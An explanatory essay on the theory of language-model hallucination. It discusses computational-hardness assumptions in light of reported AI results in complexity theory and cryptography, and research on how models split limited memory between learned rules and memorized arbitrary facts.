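Their main reply is a proof that training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. The model can still make errors on infinitely many questions, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on, with the share halving each time. Infinitely many questions are longer than 20 characters,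 but together they come up about once in a million times, so a model that answered all the shorter ones correctly would almost never be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues compare this to information theory, where engineers routinely ignore errors on sets of very small probability.

The reply succeeds against the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that real training data are sufficient. The theorem assumes nothing about the correct answers, so the model has no pattern to rely on, and the data must cover nearly all the likely questions. Even strings of just 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, number about 4 × 10^28. If the data did cover the likely questions, the missing mass would be close to zero, and so would the minimum error rate given by the theorem on birthdays.

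A question can be too hard for a model to answer even though its answer is computable, and such questions need not be rare. If 10% of the questions put to a model asked it to decrypt random ciphertexts, the model would have to guess or abstain on all of them.

### How secure the hardness assumptions are

The decryption bound depends on the existence of secure encryption, which nobody has proved. Secure symmetric-key encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, exists if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all randomly chosen inputs.

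One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution. A proposed key is easy to check against a few known messages, so if P = NP, a computer could in theory find the key efficiently too. A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee secure encryption, because it would show only that some cases are hard, while encryption needs almost every key to be hard to find.

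Quanta Magazine reported that P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to believe that P ≠ NP but notes that neither is a proof. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for any of the hardest problems in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would solve them all.

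AI has recently overturned a related belief. The problem 3-SAT asks whether one can set n true/false variables so that a formula made of three-variable conditions comes out true. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow describes the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted this in October. Its running time is roughly

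2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the algorithm does not help anyone find a key. One can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs extra variables for the cipher's intermediate steps, and trying every setting of the variables would take longer than trying every key.

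The refutation also doesn't settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for other well-known problems in NP, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that P versus NP will require techniques that AI won't find on its own. AI has also proved that some problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

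Some encryption in current use is weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems, but said that these do not include the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

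These standards replace public-key methods such as RSA, in which anyone may know the encryption key. The companies' advice to switch to them suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods too, though the statement doesn't confirm this. But the decryption bound concerns symmetric-key ciphers. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), written a week before the joint statement, explains that symmetric ciphers such as AES have much less mathematical structure to exploit than RSA, and that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten them.

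Anthropic's Claude also found a way for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards, which are also public-key methods. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 operations, and that a panel of cryptographers found it gave conventional computers no new method of attack. But *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that algorithms the AI companies had not yet published would break some systems in use.

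No announced result therefore undermines the assumption behind the decryption bound. Even breaking a cipher might not make a model more accurate. Cryptographers would consider a 128-bit cipher broken if an attack took 2^100 steps, but that is far more steps than a model can perform. The bound also does not depend on any particular cipher, so if one were broken, the same argument would apply to another that remained secure.

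The singleton theorem on birthdays needs no assumption about computational hardness, because it holds no matter how long an algorithm runs. A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would break all ciphers with short, reusable keys, but it would not reveal a stranger's birthday that is missing from the data.

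## Family relations: facts and rules stored in one model

If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. No rule determines who Alice's father or Bob's mother is, so a model has to store both facts, as it would a birthday. It can derive the third, much as it can work out which of two numbers is larger. But it also has to store the rule for grandmothers, in the same memory as the facts.

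The example comes from *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a model divides limited memory between rules and arbitrary facts. A rule can save memory by making other facts derivable, but storing it leaves less room for facts that can't be derived.

### Three uses of memory

Xu and colleagues measure memory by mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. They express it in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For example, learning which of 365 equally likely dates is someone's birthday provides ln 365, or about 5.9 nats.

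In their setting, B is a random set of n₁ true claims from a large pool of candidates, such as who is whose parent. Θ stands for the rules, which are independent of B. Together, B and Θ determine the complete list of facts, Z̃, including all the derived ones. A random selection K from this list forms the training data S, and training on S produces the model W. What the model retains about its training data then splits exactly into three parts:

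I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z̃)

The first term is what the model has learned about the rules, and the second is what it has stored about arbitrary facts beyond what the rules reveal. Derived facts have no separate term because the other facts and the rules already determine them.

The third term measures how much someone who already knows all the facts could learn from the model about which ones were in its training data. Suppose a model is more confident about Alice's grandmother than about Dan's only because the data included a sentence about Alice's. That difference takes up memory but carries no information about who is whose grandmother. Xu and colleagues call this excess memorization. Guo and Li had earlier divided a model's memory between structure and random facts, but they did not separate out this part.

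### What rules cost

Suppose the model retains at most C nats about its training data and accepts every true arbitrary fact, which is called perfect recall. Let β be the share of false claims of the same kind that it also accepts. If true claims are a tiny fraction of the candidates, then

β ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

where C_rule is the least memory that the rules can take up and C_gen the least that excess memorization can.

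A model with a budget of 7,000 nats, 1,000 arbitrary facts to store and C_gen = 0 has 7 nats for each fact if there are no rules to learn. It must then accept at least e^−7, or about 0.0009, of all falsehoods. If the rules take 1,000 nats, each fact gets 6, and the minimum rises to about 0.0025. With a million wrong alternatives for each fact, the model would accept at least about 900 per fact in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

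To calculate C_rule, suppose there are N_Θ equally likely systems of rules, and that someone who examines the model can identify the right one except with probability ε. Then

C_rule = ln N_Θ − h(ε) − ε·ln(N_Θ − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), which is never more than 0.7. If each rule combines two relations into one of 20 possible results, it takes ln 20, or 3 nats, so 1,000 nats are enough for about 330 rules. If the identification fails 10% of the time, C_rule falls from 1,000 to about 900.

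C_gen depends on the gap between the model's average loss on facts in its training data and its average loss on other facts, with loss measured between 0 and 1. For 10,000 facts, half of them in the training data, C_gen is 2,500 times the square of this gap. A gap of 0.2 therefore accounts for at least 100 nats, which would raise the minimum in the example from 0.0025 to 0.0027.

The proof is a counting argument. At perfect recall, the accepted claims include all the true ones, so the rest of the pool can be ruled out. If the accepted claims are a share s of the pool, narrowing the search to them takes at least ln(1/s) nats per fact, the same minimum as for paper titles. The memory left for arbitrary facts is at most C − C_rule − C_gen, which limits how small s can be.

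The accepted share s includes the true claims, so the bound is weaker when facts are less sparse. For birthdays, one candidate in 365 is true, a share of 0.0027. This exceeds the 0.0025 in the example, so the bound does not rule out a model that accepts no wrong dates. Six nats per person are enough for such a model, since an exact birthday takes only 5.9.

### What rules save

The figure of 0.0009 is for a model that can ignore the derived facts. Suppose the model also has to recall 9,000 of them. Without rules, it must store each one as if it were arbitrary, so the 7,000 nats are spread across 10,000 facts. The table applies the same formula to each case.

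| Facts to recall | Memory for rules | Memory per stored fact | Minimum share of falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 arbitrary | none | 7 nats | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 arbitrary | 1,000 nats | 6 nats | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 arbitrary, 9,000 derived | none | 0.7 nats | 0.50 |
| 1,000 arbitrary, 9,000 derived | 1,000 nats | 6 nats | 0.0025 |

In this calculation, learning the rules leaves more memory per stored fact whenever

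C_rule/C < n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₂ is the number of derived facts. Rules are worth learning if their share of the memory is smaller than the share of facts they make derivable. Here they take one seventh of the memory, so they pay for themselves once there are at least 167 derived facts.

The information needed to store the rules also matters less as the number of facts grows, because the rules of kinship are the same for a thousand people as for a million. If a million arbitrary facts take at least 7 million nats to store, rules that take 1,000 nats raise that minimum by only about 0.014%.

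This assumes that deriving a fact requires no memory beyond the rule and the facts it starts from, which may not be true of a transformer. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Each person in their data had 17 relations to other people, so storing every two-step answer separately takes about 17 times as much memory as storing each person's relations once and looking up two of them in turn.

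Once a transformer has found Bob's mother in one layer, it cannot return to an earlier layer to look up her boss. It may need a second copy of the facts in its later layers, which would halve the saving.

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. They estimated how much each model had stored and compared this with an earlier finding of about 2 bits per parameter. The estimates fitted best if models that answered directly stored each fact twice, but suggested a single copy in models that wrote out the intermediate step.

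The evidence is indirect, because models trained only on one-step questions stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2. Johnston and colleagues also failed to find the intermediate answers in the models' internal states. But the errors fitted the same explanation, since models that answered directly could combine two facts in a new question only if training had included the first fact as a first step and the second as a second step.

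Some very small models never learned to combine facts. They memorized the answer to each two-step question separately, although combining facts would have given better results.

Storing the facts in suitable layers is not enough either. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning. They still failed when the researchers trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second ones into later layers. A model can therefore hold everything it needs to derive a fact and still fail to derive it.

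### Small transformers and invented relations

Xu and colleagues trained small transformers (0.66 to 18.4 million parameters) on invented relations to test how rules and facts compete. Each fact consisted of three tokens, such as one each for Alice, "father" and Bob. The training data contained all the arbitrary facts (24,704 in the main experiments) and some of the derived facts.

The researchers recorded the lowest probability that a model gave to any true fact, then counted the false versions of arbitrary facts that the model rated at least as probable. This is the number of falsehoods the model would accept at perfect recall. About 810 million false versions were possible, since any of the other 32,767 entities could replace the right answer to each arbitrary fact.

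One experiment used 4,096 rules and varied the share of derived facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. The small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest falsehoods at intermediate shares, while the larger models were less sensitive to the share. In a version with 1,024 rules, the larger models also inferred unseen derived facts almost perfectly over a wider range of shares.

In the other experiment, the researchers compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, keeping the numbers of arbitrary and derived facts in the training data the same. Models of a given size generally accepted more falsehoods with 6,400 rules than with fewer, and the problem was smaller in larger models. This is what one would expect if rules and facts compete for memory.

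But another possible explanation is that the models had too few examples to learn the rules well. When half of the training data were derived facts, there were about 1,500 examples of each rule with 16 rules, but fewer than four with 6,400. The measure could make poor learning of the rules look like a failure to remember arbitrary facts, because its cut-off is the lowest probability the model gives to any true fact. A single derived fact with a low probability therefore lowers the cut-off for all the other facts, which puts more falsehoods above it.

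The smallest model may have been limited by how it represented tokens rather than by total memory. It used only eight numbers per token, which may have made it hard to tell 32,768 entities apart. An arbitrary fact takes at most 15 bits here, so all 24,704 take at most about 370,000 bits, well under the 1.3 million the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

Xu and colleagues say the experiments provide only qualitative evidence because they did not measure the three kinds of information. They add that the theorem requires perfect recall and independence between rules and facts, and that it does not show how training divides memory or whether a real model can reach the bound.

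They also analyze a much simpler learner that represents all facts with one bell curve. Arbitrary facts are numbers centered on 0, and derived facts are numbers centered on θ. If a share a of the training data consists of derived facts, the curve is centered near a·θ. The learner accepts every number within some distance of that center. Covering both groups requires a wide range, so the learner also accepts many falsehoods.

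Choosing the best mixture reduces this problem but cannot remove it. If the standard deviations of the two groups are 0.5 and 0.7 and the learner must recall 90% of each group, it accepts at least 80% of the false numbers it proposes when θ = 1 and at least 92% when θ = 2. These percentages do not apply to language models, because a large network does not have to store its knowledge in a single number.

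### A rule and its exceptions in one network

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) ask whether one network can both learn a rule and remember facts that do not follow it. They got the initial idea from a conversation in which ChatGPT also cited a paper that does not exist.

Each training example in their model is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For a share 1 − ε of the examples, the label follows a rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the numbers. For the remaining share ε, the label is random, and these examples are the facts. Nothing in the training data marks which examples are facts and which follow the rule.

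The network cannot distinguish the random labels from mistakes in the data. Most research on such data measures only how well a network learns the rule despite the noise. Farné and colleagues also test whether the network can reproduce the random labels. An English speaker similarly needs to know both the regular past tense and that "go" becomes "went".

A network that computes only a weighted sum cannot both learn the rule and memorize random labels well. If its weights matched the rule exactly, it would get a random label right only half the time. Adjusting the weights to fit the random labels moves them away from the rule. The researchers control this trade-off with a penalty on large weights. A weaker penalty improves memory, but the network learns the rule best when the penalty has an intermediate strength.

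Much wider networks can both learn the rule and store the facts. Farné and colleagues analyze kernel methods, which predict a label by comparing an example with all the training examples. Their methods are equivalent to an extremely wide network in which training changes only the last layer. Two numbers determine how such a network performs. The first, μ₁, is the strength of its linear part, which can learn the rule. The second, μ⋆, is the strength of its nonlinear part, which can store exceptions. If μ⋆ is above zero, the network stores every fact as the penalty approaches zero.

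For the squared-error loss, the network can learn the rule as well as any of these kernel methods and still remember every fact if

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The ratio is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so a network with more facts to remember needs a stronger nonlinear part. If the ratio is higher than the value for its share of random labels, the network can learn the rule equally well only under a penalty that makes it forget some facts. If the ratio is lower, the network remembers all the facts but learns the rule less well.

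With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples for each of the d numbers, a network with the ideal ratio gets 20.8% of new cases wrong and reproduces every fact in its training data. No method could get below 20.1%, so memorizing the facts adds at most 0.7 percentage points of error.

The disadvantage grows with the amount of data. If some labels are random, the error of these networks falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, while the lowest possible error falls in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as much data, their error falls by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can both learn at the faster rate and remember the facts.

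They also tested photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, while automobiles had random labels. In the main experiment, 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were automobiles. They trained networks with two and four layers, then refitted only the last step with different penalties.

With random, untrained features in a two-layer network, the best penalty for telling cats from dogs left the network unable to reproduce many of the automobile labels. Training the features improved both abilities. With the best setting for cats and dogs, the four-layer network also reproduced every automobile label. Farné and colleagues caution that this does not show depth alone was responsible.

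The photographs were probably easier than the theoretical case in one respect, because automobiles look different from cats and dogs. A network can use that difference to separate the random labels from those that follow the rule. In the theory, nothing about an example reveals whether its label follows the rule. Language is often closer to the photographs, since a question about a birthday looks different from one about a plural. But irregular verbs are closer to the theory, because little about the form of "go" shows that it is irregular.

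Farné and colleagues measure forgetting, not hallucination. They test whether the network recalls the labels of automobiles it has seen, but not whether it is confident about new automobiles, whose labels it could not know.

### How training divides the memory

None of these results shows how a language model will divide its memory during pretraining. Frequency in the training data has a large effect, as it did for famous and obscure papers.

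Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, model text as facts expressed through syntax. The syntax has a fixed number of parameters, while new facts, most of them rare, keep appearing as the text grows. The authors prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the avoidable loss from syntax falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of training sentences. The avoidable loss from facts is guaranteed to fall only as fast as 1/N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and rises as more of the text concerns rare facts. If α = 0.5, 100 times as much text lowers the bound on syntax loss by a factor of 100 and the bound on fact loss by a factor of 10.

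The model therefore learns syntax first, then common facts, then rarer ones. Experiments with invented profiles showed the same order. However, no fact in this theory follows from others, so the theory shows the advantage of common patterns but not how a rule about grandmothers reduces what the model has to store.

What a model learns can change abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Below the threshold, more training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost none of 320,000 biographies after training on each about 3,000 times. The singleton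 theorem could not have predicted this failure, because these facts were far from singletons.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack who always adds the item with the most value for its size. When the model is small, using memory for web text lowers the loss most. As the model grows, each additional bit used for web text helps less, until storing biographies helps more. All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth learning at about the same model size.

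The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(1+*a*), where M is the model's size and *a* measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. Doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that appear slightly less than half as often.

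Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points. A rule also has to be useful often enough for the model to store it, even if the model could derive many facts from it.

Because frequency matters so much, a model can learn more when its training text contains fewer facts. Keeping a random 56% of the biographies, without changing their total share of the text, raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts when the text also included short records of each person's name, birth date and occupation. These records equaled 30% of the original text.

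### When rules help and when they hurt

Rules should save memory overall when they appear often in the model's training text and apply to many facts that the model needs. Kinship rules probably meet both conditions, since a few hundred of them apply to every family. The memory needed to store the rules is more noticeable in a small model, or when there are many rules that each apply to only a few facts.

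Rules can save memory overall without helping a model remember rare arbitrary facts, because training may use the freed memory for other common patterns. A model could therefore become better at reasoning about families without remembering any more about a particular family. A larger model might improve at both, as the larger models did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

Rules can also spread errors, but the theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes perfect recall. If a model is wrong about 5% of fathers and, independently, 5% of mothers, and an error about either the child's father or the father's mother produces the wrong grandmother, the model gets nearly 10% of paternal grandmothers wrong. One wrong father can also give a child the wrong aunts, uncles and cousins. These errors agree with one another, so checking the model's answers for consistency would not reveal them.

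The training data in Xu and colleagues' experiments contained every arbitrary fact. Real text leaves out many people's parents, and those gaps cause errors however much memory a model has. Xu and colleagues also assume that the rules give no information about the arbitrary facts, but a surname is often a clue to who someone's father is.

A model with access to a register of births could look up the arbitrary facts, such as who Alice's parents are. It would only have to store the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, which it could use to work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother.
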